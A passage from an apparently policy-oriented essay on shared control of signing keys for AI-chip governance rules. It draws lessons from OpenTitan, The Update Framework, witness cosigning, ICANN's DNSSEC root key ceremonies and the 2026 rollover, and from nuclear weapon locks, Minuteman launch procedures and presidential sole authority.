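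OpenTitan, another open-source security chip, leaves its maker with power over later owners' keys. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes permanent public keys that belong to the "Silicon Creator", the company involved in making the chip. When a chip changes hands, *Ownership Transfer* allows either the creator or the current owner to endorse the new owner's keys. This is reasonable for equipment that people resell, but on a policy chip it would let the maker install new key holders without asking the existing ones.

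Whoever loads the first key list at the factory could load a different one on a few chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that a separate party test the guarantee processors, send chips to customers at random and take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 - 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 100 altered devices, it would be about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a plan to control a whole country's chips than a plan to free one private cluster from the rules, although random delivery would make it hard to gather the altered chips in one place. Every chip could also report the fingerprint of its key list for buyers to compare with a published one. But a chip could be built to report one list and use another, so sampling would still be necessary.

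Factories load secret identities as well as public keys. CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to consider whether anyone in that process could put the same secret into several devices. Two policy chips with the same identity might both run on a single license.

### Replacing a key holder

Key holders retire, lose keys and get hacked, so the chip's list of accepted keys sometimes has to change. Caliptra's vendor list holds up to four elliptic-curve keys. Its fuses can disable a key, but nobody can add one. The same design in a policy chip would stop anyone from adding their allies' keys, but it would also keep out an agency created after the chip was made.

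The Update Framework, a widely used design for securing software updates, allows new signing keys to be added. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues introduced it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). A signed root file lists the public keys for each job and the number of signatures each job needs. A new root file must meet the signature requirements of both the old file and the new one, which shows that the old signers consent to the change and that the new signers can use their keys. The version number must go up by exactly one, so a device that has been in storage for two years applies every change in order.

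Suppose A, B, C, D and E hold keys, any three can approve a new root file, and the group wants to replace E with F. A, B and C are on both the old and new lists, so their three signatures meet the threshold for each. The same three could also replace D. The Update Framework lets the root file set a higher threshold for changing itself than for ordinary updates, and a policy chip should do the same. If any change to the list needed four of the five signatures, three captured keyholders could still impose rules, but they couldn't replace the others to make their control permanent. Requiring all five would protect better against capture, but one lost key would then freeze the list forever.

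### Two conflicting updates

Two chips can end up running different rules even if every check passes on both. Aarne and Petrie describe how this could happen among states. All the key holders sign a stricter ruleset. A few of them then secretly sign an extension of the old one and load it in some of their own data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. A domestic faction could do the same to keep its friends' chips on the old rules.

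The number of key holders who must cheat to approve two conflicting files depends on the thresholds. If one file needs signatures from a of the n key holders and the other needs b, at least a + b - n people must sign both. If each file needs three of five signatures, that is at least one person. One dishonest key holder could sign one version with two honest colleagues and the other version with the remaining two, and none of the four would know. If each file needs four of five, at least three people would have to sign both.

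As a technical remedy, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each private key inside its own guarantee processor, a signing device that would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record of what it had signed, and refuse to sign anything that conflicted with that record. They leave the details to further research, and the idea has at least two weaknesses. It works only if the device holds the sole copy of the key. If one of the backups that Petrie recommends kept a separate record, it could sign what the original refused. Key holders could also issue contradictory rules under successive serial numbers, for example by signing number 41 for all chips and then number 42, which restores the old rules for a few of them.

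Another remedy is for chips to report which version of the rules they run, but Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner could claim some chips were lost in transit and secretly run the old rules on them. They also consider requiring more signatures for an extension, which makes cheating harder but lets a few key holders block the extension until the others meet their demands.

### How outsiders can see what was signed

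Key holders sign a fingerprint, which tells a human reader nothing. Before signing they need the rule's source code, an explanation in ordinary language, and a way to confirm that this code produces the file in front of them. Reproducible builds provide the last of these. The developers fix everything that might vary when a computer turns source code into a program, such as the compiler version and the embedded dates. Two teams working separately should then get identical files with identical fingerprints. Otherwise the public could read a harmless rule while the chips ran a different one. (Key holders can be deceived in other ways too, which a later section covers.)

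Dalrymple wanted the hardware to restrict its owner only under openly disclosed policies, with no "secret lever" for shutting someone down. But he would let policies include some confidential data, such as security tests that would be useless once published. A faction could hide a targeted condition in that data. Limiting the secret part to test questions and excluding program code would reduce the danger, though someone trustworthy would still have to read it.

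A public log makes it harder to use a signed file in secret. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole list. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that a file is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A chip could require this proof before installing anything, even without an internet connection.

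The operator of the log could still show one version to a targeted company and another to everyone else. Witness cosigning addresses this by having many independent organizations sign each new state of the log. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) tested a system called CoSi, in which witnesses arranged in a tree combine their contributions into one compact signature. More than 8,000 witnesses could cosign a statement in under two seconds. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, 2019) found that CoSi was vulnerable to attackers who run many signing sessions at once, a problem that FROST's binding factor solves. A policy chip would need a version that fixes this weakness and is also quantum-resistant. If each witness instead provided a separate ML-DSA signature of the largest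 size, 4,627 bytes, a hundred witnesses would add about 460 kilobytes to an update.

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) combines witnesses with reproducible builds. Some servers rebuild each release from its source code, and others confirm that it follows the project's release policy before they cosign it. In tests on packages from Debian, a Linux operating system, this took an average of five minutes per release. That delay is acceptable for a ruleset that officials have debated for weeks, but individual licenses for a million chips would have to go into the log in batches.

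A witness in CoSi mainly certifies that a file has been made public, and may cosign an unjust rule. If the chip requires every witness's signature, any one of them can block a rule by refusing to sign. It seems sensible to require signatures from about two-thirds of the witnesses, and to include universities, companies and foreign organizations among them so that one government can't silence enough witnesses to block a rule.

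### A delay before the rule takes effect

Publishing a rule is of limited use if chips adopt it immediately. The chip could refuse to activate a ruleset until, say, 14 days after it entered the log, which would give opponents time to read the code and go to court.

The court would then need a way to stop a file that already has valid signatures. It could order the key holders to sign a replacement with a higher version number, but the people who approved the original would have to cooperate. Alternatively, the chip could accept a signed cancellation during the waiting period. This would be faster, but it would make whoever signs cancellations a new key holder with a veto.

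A delay is dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw is while every chip stays vulnerable for two weeks. If the last license that allows the old version is issued on day 14 and lasts 90 days, some owners could keep running the flawed version until day 104. Publishing only the fingerprint at first would keep the flaw secret, but the court would have nothing to read. The delay would also hold up the rapid rule changes that Dalrymple wanted for responding to an AI catastrophe. No single setting allows both a two-week review and a ten-minute response.

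One compromise would be an emergency route that requires four signatures instead of the usual three. A ruleset approved this way would expire after a week unless it also went through the normal process. The chip can't verify that an emergency is real, so a faction with four signatures could use this route whenever it wanted, but it would have to do so publicly and sign again every week.

The chip also needs a reliable way to track the date. An owner who could slow its clock would keep a rule in force after it expired, and someone who could push the clock forward would skip the waiting period and make licenses run out early. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles, but warn that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up permitted time on the counter. Petrie's locking circuits need no clock because they count the operations a license allows, but that count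 doesn't measure how many days have passed. The chip could enforce the waiting period without a clock by requiring two sets of witness signatures dated at least 14 days apart, though it would have to rely on the witnesses' dates.

### An update aimed at one company

Suppose any three of five key holders can approve a ruleset, and a faction that controls three of them wants to stop a cloud company from training large models. The faction could sign a ruleset that lists the serial numbers of the company's 40,000 chips and caps training runs on those chips at a thousandth of everyone else's limit. Or it could leave out the serial numbers and apply the cap to any cluster with a particular network layout that only this company uses.

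| Check | Ruleset that lists the company's chips | Ruleset that describes the company's network |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys, approval rule, version, expiry | Passes | Passes |
| Target devices | Passes on the listed chips, unless chips refuse any ruleset with a device list | Passes on every chip |
| Serial numbers in signing devices | Passes, because nothing conflicts with it | Passes |
| Reproducible build | Passes, and anyone can see the list | Passes, and an expert reader might see the purpose |
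| Log and witnesses | Passes, but only once the file is public | Passes, but only once the file is public |
| 14-day delay | Gives the company time to sue | Gives time only if someone notices in time |

The only automatic protection in the table is a ban on device lists, and the second ruleset gets around it. A stronger check would have to recognize an unfair rule, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define fairness between parties precisely enough for a chip. They think a ratchet, which only lets rules become more permissive, is more feasible. The simplest ratchet is to let owners decline updates. The company would then be safe from the new cap, but the country could no longer tighten any rule or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

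The faction could also block the company without changing the ruleset. If the chips need licenses issued under the same three-of-five rule, the faction's three members can refuse to renew the company's licenses, and these checks would have no file to examine. If licenses were also recorded in the public log, people could at least see that the company had stopped receiving them.

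## How the internet's root key is used in public ceremonies

The internet's domain name system has had a root signing key under shared control since 2010. About four times a year, staff and outside participants meet in a locked room in Virginia or California, use the key for a few minutes on camera, and lock it away again. These ceremonies have left a long public record of how people share control of a signing key, including what they did when something broke.

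### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its original design had no strong protection against false answers, so an attacker on the network could send someone to a counterfeit site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures. The chain starts at the root zone, a short file that lists where to find .com, .org and every other top-level domain, with a fingerprint of the key each one uses. The operator of .org in turn signs the fingerprint of example.org's key.

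Verisign, an American company, signs the entries in the root zone, the top level of the domain name system, with a zone signing key. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the root key through an affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The root key signs only the list of keys valid for the root zone, including Verisign's. Internet providers and companies run servers called resolvers, which look up names for users. Each resolver that uses DNSSEC stores the public half of the root key and checks the chain of signatures starting with that key.

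A thief with the private root key could sign a false key list, then use it to forge everything below the root. People whose traffic the thief could intercept would get false answers that passed every check, and nobody else might notice. The ceremonies exist to make secret use of the key difficult and to give outsiders a reason to believe it hasn't happened.

### A ceremony in August 2026

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) contains the records of a ceremony in El Segundo, California, on August 12, 2026. Its purposes were to sign Verisign's keys for October to December and to destroy two old HSMs. It started at 1 p.m., with four hours set aside and the next day in reserve. The rules on who must take part are in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025):

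1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers each open a safe. One safe holds the HSMs and encrypted backups of the root key, and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
3. At least three of seven crypto officers open their deposit boxes with physical keys that they have brought with them. Each takes out a smart card sealed in a tamper-evident bag. These officers come from the wider internet community and may not work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.
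4. The officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time, which enables it to sign.

That makes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold two roles. The cards' PIN adds no secrecy, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets it to 11223344 for every card.

The computer that sends files to the HSM has no network connection, so staff carry Verisign's public keys to it in a file on removable media. To make sure nobody has swapped the file, they compare its fingerprint with that of Verisign's copy over a separate channel, such as the telephone. The computer also checks that Verisign has signed each set of keys with the matching private key. The HSM then signs nine key lists, one for each ten-day period of the quarter, and each signature is valid for 21 days. Verisign publishes the lists in turn.

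In August, four signing runs took place between 3:01 and 3:17 p.m., according to the log time stamps. ICANN needed more than one because it planned to replace the root key itself in October. One run produced signatures for going ahead with the replacement, and the others for postponing or reversing it. After the signing, the officers can switch the HSM off with their cards, preferably ones they didn't use to switch it on, so that they discover a faulty card before they need it.

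ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies live. For this one it also published the script annotated with what happened, footage from three cameras, the logs of the HSM and the signing computer, and a copy of the computer's operating system with its fingerprint. The records usually appear quickly. In *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials*, Aaron Foley (2026), who manages the keys at IANA, announced those of the previous February ceremony eight days after it took place. Once a year an accounting firm audits the whole operation. ICANN's side pays for the audit, but the firm must be independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor.

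### Three cards and one complete key

The HSM holds the complete private root key. The officers' cards only allow the HSM to use the key and do not contain shares of it. The HSM produces an ordinary signature in RSA, an older and very common scheme. This is quorum activation, not threshold signing. As with any HSM that holds a complete key, someone who extracted the key could sign alone, without any cards.

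A resolver could not detect this, because it checks one signature against one public key. The rule that three of the seven officers must attend is in the HSM's settings and ICANN's procedures, not in the resolver. By contrast, a guarantee processor that counts separate signatures would enforce its approval rule itself.

An officer's card helps switch on the HSM for a session, during which the HSM signs what the computer sends. Unlike a partial signature in FROST, the card isn't tied to a particular file. ICANN's policy allows the root key to sign only the root zone's key lists, and three officers must stay while the HSM is active. They still depend on the software to send the right file and on the screen to show the right fingerprint.

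A different group, the recovery key share holders, has pieces of a secret that decrypts the backup copies of the root key. Here ICANN does use secret sharing of the kind Shamir invented. Each group's threshold is the same in the practice statement of April 2025 and the policy of October 2025.

| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to act | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Smallest blocking set | 5 | 3 |
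| What each one has | A physical key to a deposit box | A piece of the key that encrypts the backups |
| Where the secret is | On a card in ICANN's safe | In the holder's own custody, in scattered locations |
| When ICANN needs them | At every normal signing | When it has to restore a key from backup |

Five share holders could rebuild the encryption key among themselves, but they would have nothing to decrypt, because the backups are in ICANN's safes. ICANN asks each holder once a year to prove that they still have their piece. The groups are less strictly separated for ICANN's newer HSMs. Under the practice statement, five of seven recovery key share holders or crypto officers can rebuild the key used to transfer secrets between those devices.

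### What a lone insider cannot do

According to the practice statement, the chance of finding enough colluding people in the required roles is below one in a million if 5 percent of them are dishonest. The arithmetic works assuming one administrator, one witness, two possible controllers for each safe and seven officers. The chance that the administrator and witness are both dishonest is 0.05², or 0.25 percent. The chance that each safe has at least one dishonest controller is 0.0975², or about 0.95 percent. The chance of at least three dishonest officers is about 0.38 percent. Multiplying these gives roughly 1 in 11 million.

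This estimate assumes that each person acts independently, but the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all serve the same operator. If their management ordered them to cooperate, the probability would be the officers' 0.38 percent alone, or about 1 in 270.

The ceremonies protect strongly against one corrupt employee, who can't even enter the safe room alone. Secret misuse during a ceremony would also be hard, because outsiders are in the room and anyone can replay the film. But the records cover only what happens in the facility, so if someone had copied the key years earlier and used it elsewhere, the films wouldn't show that use.

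ICANN keeps the buildings, the HSMs and the cards. Its side also screens the officers and keeps the list of them. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend the practice statement, and it decides for itself which changes are minor enough to make without notice. The two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, have separate equipment, but US authorities could reach both because they are in the same country, and a court could order the custodians to act. A later section discusses these risks.

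The ceremony also leaves Verisign with a great deal of power. Officers see Verisign's public keys, but not what Verisign signs during the following three months. If it signed a false entry for .org, the root key's signature on the key list would still be valid and no camera would show anything wrong. The practice statement does forbid anyone who helps control the root key from also helping control Verisign's keys.

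### A broken lock and a pandemic

In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, which delayed the ceremony until staff could open the safe. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* gives the ceremony's date as February 16. That was more than six weeks before the new signatures had to take effect, so the delay did not harm users.

The failure left the separation of powers largely intact. Someone who forces a safe open takes over its controller's role, but the other roles remain. The equipment safe holds HSMs that don't work without cards, and the other safe holds locked deposit boxes whose keys the officers have. ICANN now treats work on the safes as something outsiders should be able to inspect. In April 2026 it filmed the maintenance of each safe in Culpeper as a separate session, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes the footage.

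The pandemic had a much larger effect because officers could not travel to the ceremony of April 23, 2020. They sent their physical keys ahead and followed the proceedings remotely, so ICANN's staff had the HSMs, the cards and the keys to the boxes in one place. An officer who saw something wrong could object over a video link, but could no longer stop the signing by refusing to unlock a box. Officers could withhold consent only before the ceremony, by not sending their keys.

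On April 7, 2020, sixteen days before the April ceremony, ICANN added a section on "variances" to the practice statement. It permits departures from normal controls in a disaster if the operator's management agrees to them and documents them. ICANN also allowed itself to produce signatures further in advance. The April ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, and the next, in February 2021, covered another three. Only one ceremony took place between those of April 2020 and October 2021, where a normal calendar would have had about five.

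Signing ahead protected the internet against disruption from a long lockdown. But because the signatures already existed, a refusal by the officers would have had no effect for most of a year. ICANN stores signatures made in advance and passes them to Verisign as they fall due. Under the current rules, both organizations and their executives must agree to this arrangement, while the officers are only informed. A country that signed chip licenses nine months ahead would get similar protection against a deadlock among its key holders, but whoever stored the licenses could decide which chips received them.

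The current emergency rules allow more than was done in 2020. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes on film and use the cards without the officers if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. Removing the officers from the calculation above raises the chance of enough dishonest people from about 1 in 11 million to about 1 in 42,000, even if everyone is still independent.

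So the officers don't have a cryptographic veto. Five of the seven can prevent a normal ceremony by staying away, but ICANN could still produce the signature by destroying some locks in front of a camera. That would embarrass an honest organization and give the public clear evidence of a dispute. The equivalent for chips would be a ministry that stored a court's signing card in its own safe and could drill the safe open.

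### Replacing the root key in 2026

ICANN and Verisign changed the root key for the first time in October 2018. They meant to repeat this every three years, but the second change took eight. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, blame the pandemic first and then the hardware. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but retired it because the HSMs had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. It moved to another vendor's devices and started again. Its ceremony list, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and a notice from Japan's domain registry supply the main dates:

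| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 26, 2024 | ICANN generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| July 17, 2024 | It imports the key at its other site |
| January 11, 2025 | The new public key first appears in the root zone |
| February 10, 2025 | Resolvers begin to trust it automatically |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| January 11, 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |

Many resolvers trust a new root key only after it has appeared for 30 days in a list signed by the old key. An intruder who briefly held the old key therefore could not make these resolvers trust a new one immediately. This is a working example of the delay that the previous section considered for chips.

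Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN tracked the uptake of the new root key through signals that some resolvers send about the keys they trust. After about 500 days, more than 95 percent of those resolvers had the new key, almost the same share as in the first changeover. The figure leaves out resolvers that send no signals, and it counts machines rather than users. In 2017, the signals were so contradictory that ICANN postponed the first changeover by a year to investigate. About 3.5 percent of the resolvers in the recent data still stored the root key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

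The switch to the new key took place on October 11, 2026, at 14:00 UTC. Japan's registry, JPRS, relayed ICANN's October 15 statement that the change had gone as planned (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. A resolver that checks signatures but lacks the new key can't confirm any answer, so its users lose access to websites, as ICANN (2026) had warned in May. ICANN and Verisign can still return to the old key if more serious trouble appears before they revoke it in January.

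The organizers had 21 months between publishing the new root key and relying on it, and nearly all the resolvers they could measure updated in time. But if 95 percent of a fleet of one million chips had a new policy key on the day of the switch, licenses signed only with that key would not work on the other 50,000. A country would need to keep the old key in service until it had found those chips, or send technicians.

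### Which parts would work for chip policy keys

The content of a root signature is easy to check, because a phone call and a key fingerprint can confirm within minutes whether a public key belongs to Verisign. The signing also takes place every quarter and follows much the same script each time. IANA's guide *Trusted Community Representative Roles* therefore gives officers the task of witnessing the ceremony and reporting back to the internet community, and they don't have to decide whether a domain such as .org should have an entry.

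A new chip rule would give its signers much more to disagree about than the root key does. Suppose a proposal would lower the limit on unlicensed training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The signers could confirm that they have the right file, built from the published source code, without knowing whether the country should adopt the rule. The rule might cost one company a year's work. Officers chosen for their technical reputation have no obvious right to make that choice, and if they only certified the procedure, whoever wrote the file would be making it.

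People who run resolvers can also reject the root key, but chip owners couldn't reject a policy key in the same way, because governed chips are meant to prevent their owners from switching off the checks. Each resolver's operator decides which root key it trusts. If a faction seized ICANN's safes and signed false lists, operators around the world could install a different key or switch off the checks. This would be slow and chaotic, but it limits what the faction could gain.

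Dividing the work as ICANN and Verisign do might help with the large number of signatures needed. A quarterly ceremony could handle rulesets, but it couldn't issue device licenses to a million chips. For those licenses, key holders could use the ceremony to approve a second key for three months, and a licensing office could sign with that key every day, as Verisign does with its own. The office would then have the same kind of power as Verisign, so its licenses should also go in the public log.

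ICANN's procedures would be worth copying almost unchanged: published scripts and software, outside witnesses, regular tests of spare cards, and signatures prepared in advance in case a change has to be reversed. Its custody arrangements would not suit a country trying to guard against its own government. A safer design would have each key holder run a ceremony like this in its own building, with its own HSM and key, while the chip counted the separate signatures. A faction that drilled open every box in one building would still have only one of the signatures it needed.

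## How nuclear weapons are locked and who can unlock them

The internet's root key signs routine lists that few people argue about. For decisions with much higher stakes, the usual precedent is nuclear weapons, and Sastry and colleagues cite the coded locks on them when they discuss shared control of AI chips. People often describe nuclear control as "two keys", which runs together three separate controls:

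| Control | What it requires | Whom it restrains | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Nobody handles or operates the weapon alone | One technician, guard or launch officer | Two who agree with each other, or a superior whom both obey |
| Permissive action link (PAL) | The right code, before the weapon will work | Anyone who has the weapon but lacks the code | Whoever holds the code |
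| Authority to order use | In the United States, an order from the president | Commanders who might act on their own | The president |

Under the American military's two-person rule, both people must be authorized for the task, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents on nuclear command, lists a 2013 Air Force instruction on this "Two-Person Concept". By that standard, a court that held a policy key would not count as a second person if nobody there could read a ruleset.

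### Locks for weapons on allied soil

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) largely because it had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American custodians kept formal possession of the weapons in peacetime, but allied pilots and missile crews would have used some of them in a war. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reproduces a collection of declassified documents.

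President Kennedy had similar doubts. In April 1961, two and a half months after he took office, his staff issued a memorandum on securing NATO's weapons against unauthorized use, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*. That August, as a crisis built over Berlin, he asked his defense secretary for urgent measures to strengthen control. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, reports that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way. They mainly feared that an ally would seize a weapon and that a deranged individual would try to fire one.

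The decision came in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy issued on June 6. Attached was a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things that a "permissive link" might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
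3. stop American or allied forces from using weapons without permission during a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards met the first aim at least partly. For the third, he claimed only that the available locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use. The fourth was not achievable until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

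Wiesner was advising the president on how to control everyone else, and none of the four aims deals with a president who gives a reckless or unlawful order.

Wiesner offered five programs of increasing scope. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American forces assigned to NATO, so the order applied to his own officers as well as to foreigners. Wiesner put its total cost at $23.4 million and expected installation to finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the work its highest priority, as the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records.

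### What a coded lock does

The early devices were simple. For aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Bombs that could not easily take that lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The weapon could not go off without the plug. Soldiers would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The program had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett missile, which posed a particular problem because it was so small and might be so close to the front.

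A person can defeat a combination lock over a socket by breaking the metal around it. Wiesner therefore wanted future weapons to have a lock built into their electronics, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". Later designs moved toward this, and some store the weapon's firing instructions in encrypted form, so a person who cuts out the lock still lacks information the weapon needs to detonate properly.

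Later PALs also limit attempts at the code. Suppose a code has six digits, which gives a million possibilities. Someone who could enter one every five seconds could try them all in 58 days, but if the lock shut down after ten wrong entries, the chance of guessing right would be 1 in 100,000. A policy key doesn't need this protection, because a valid signature is far too hard to guess however many times someone tries.

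Other features disable the weapon. Its custodians may be able to ruin essential parts on command if a base is about to be captured, and some weapons can wreck themselves without a nuclear explosion when they detect tampering. The flexHEG enclosure, which wipes the secrets on an AI chip when someone breaks in, uses the same idea. In both cases the designers accept the loss of an expensive device to keep a thief from using it. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the nuclear versions work because the details of current weapons are secret.

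A government that installs locks must still decide who should have the codes. Wiesner pointed out that the codes "could be held at any echelon of command", including by the American custodian standing next to the weapon. Giving the custodian the code would make the weapon as ready to use as an unlocked one, and as risky. A government could therefore install every lock it had promised and then undo most of the benefit by handing out the codes, and an inspector looking at the weapon would see no difference.

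### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman, the American land-based long-range missile, sits in underground silos across several northern states. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centers, miles apart, with two officers on duty in each. Former launch officers and the Air Force have publicly described the launch procedure many times.

A launch order reaches the centers as a coded message. Both officers check it against authentication codes that they keep in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. The message also carries the code that unlocks the missiles, so the officers can't launch without it, even if they both agree to. They then turn their switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to work both.

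A center that completes these steps has cast one vote. The missiles launch when a second center also votes to launch, which normally means that four officers in two separate places have acted on the order. Requiring two centers protects against a pair of officers who conspire, or one who threatens the other at gunpoint. It also provides an independent check on the message, because the second crew receives and authenticates it separately.

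Concurrence protects much less against an order that is valid but wrong. Under a 2-of-5 rule, any two of the five centers can approve a launch, so a blocking set needs 5 - 2 + 1 = 4 centers. If each crew independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least four would refuse would be about 1 in 2,200. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two refusals would be enough to block the launch, and the chance of at least two would be about 8 percent. The low threshold makes sense for a force that might lose several centers in an attack and must still be able to respond.

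The rule also limits the crews to confirming that the message is genuine and carrying it out, with no role in judging whether the strike is a good idea. A guarantee processor that counted signatures would similarly check that an instruction was authorized without evaluating the decision behind it.

### The president needs no second approval

No two-person rule applies to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order their use without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. This power is called sole authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The Defense Department reaffirmed sole authority in a report to Congress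 in 2024.

In a crisis, the president would confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. An aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president would choose a plan, then read codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove the president's identity to officers at the Pentagon. The officers would then have the order carried out through Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

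The military's command posts hold the codes that unlock the missiles, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedures. The president's codes do not unlock anything. Law and discipline require the command posts to have the president's order, but no lock in the weapon checks whether they have it. The physical controls therefore most constrain the people below the command posts.

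A single holder can also lose the codes. The Federation of American Scientists repeats a report that President Clinton mislaid his for months. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with his code card still in a pocket. The FBI later recovered the card from the trash.

### Speed against a second consent

The main argument for sole authority is that the president may have little time to decide. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time for officers to detect and assess the attack and to send the order. If a second person had to agree, an enemy might hope to win by killing or cutting off that person. The Congressional Research Service also reports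 the view that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, because the president can choose the response that fits the attack.

Defenders also like having one elected person responsible. If five officials shared the decision, each could blame the others, and soldiers might receive conflicting orders. These concerns have some merit, particularly the danger of conflicting orders. But holding a president to account after a nuclear war would be difficult, and voters can't reverse the decision.

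The case for requiring a second consent begins with uses of nuclear weapons that would not be a reply to incoming missiles. The United States has never promised not to use them first, and a first strike might follow days or weeks of deliberation. Stone (1984) argued in *Common Ground* that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war could and should have to deal with Congress. Critics of the president's sole authority add that several Cold War warnings of attack were false, and that a president might be drunk, ill or unstable. In a poll that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with that authority.

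Both sides mostly agree about an attack already in progress, when there would be no time to ask Congress. They mainly disagree about whether the law can distinguish that case from a first strike clearly enough to require a second consent for a first strike without slowing the response to an attack.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that someone has attacked the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons.

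The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would put the second consent inside the executive branch. The defense secretary would have to certify to Congress that a first strike was valid and legal, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8902* (2022), an earlier and weaker version of the idea, would only have required the secretary to tell Congress first if a president ordered a nuclear strike and Congress had not declared war.

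The war with Iran brought new attention to the Peters bill in April 2026, but PolicySoup's tracking page, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, still listed it in committee in June. The House version of Markey's bill was also still in committee in May, according to WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Markey also drafted his text as a Senate amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill.

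Both current bills depend partly on people the president chooses. A president can dismiss a defense secretary who won't certify a strike and appoint one who will. Markey's bill requires a vote in Congress, which is much harder to get around, but its exception for retaliation depends on statements from two appointees.

The bills also would not change the equipment. If a president broke the new law, the codes and missiles would work as before, and stopping a launch would depend on officers refusing an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to an order more often than to refusal. A chip could enforce a second consent directly, by rejecting any ruleset that lacked the legislature's signature.

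### Two governments, two keys

One nuclear system did divide control between independent parties. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. The warheads belonged to the United States. A British officer had the key for launching the missile, and an American officer had a separate key for arming the warhead. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any use.

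The Thor missiles' "dual key" is closer to a divided policy key than anything in the Minuteman system. Two Minuteman launch officers answer to the same commander, but the two Thor officers answered to different governments, either of which could refuse. Both keys and the agreement are well documented, but how well the American key would have held against force is a matter of judgment. The missiles stood on bases full of British personnel, so respect for the alliance probably protected the key more than the lock did.

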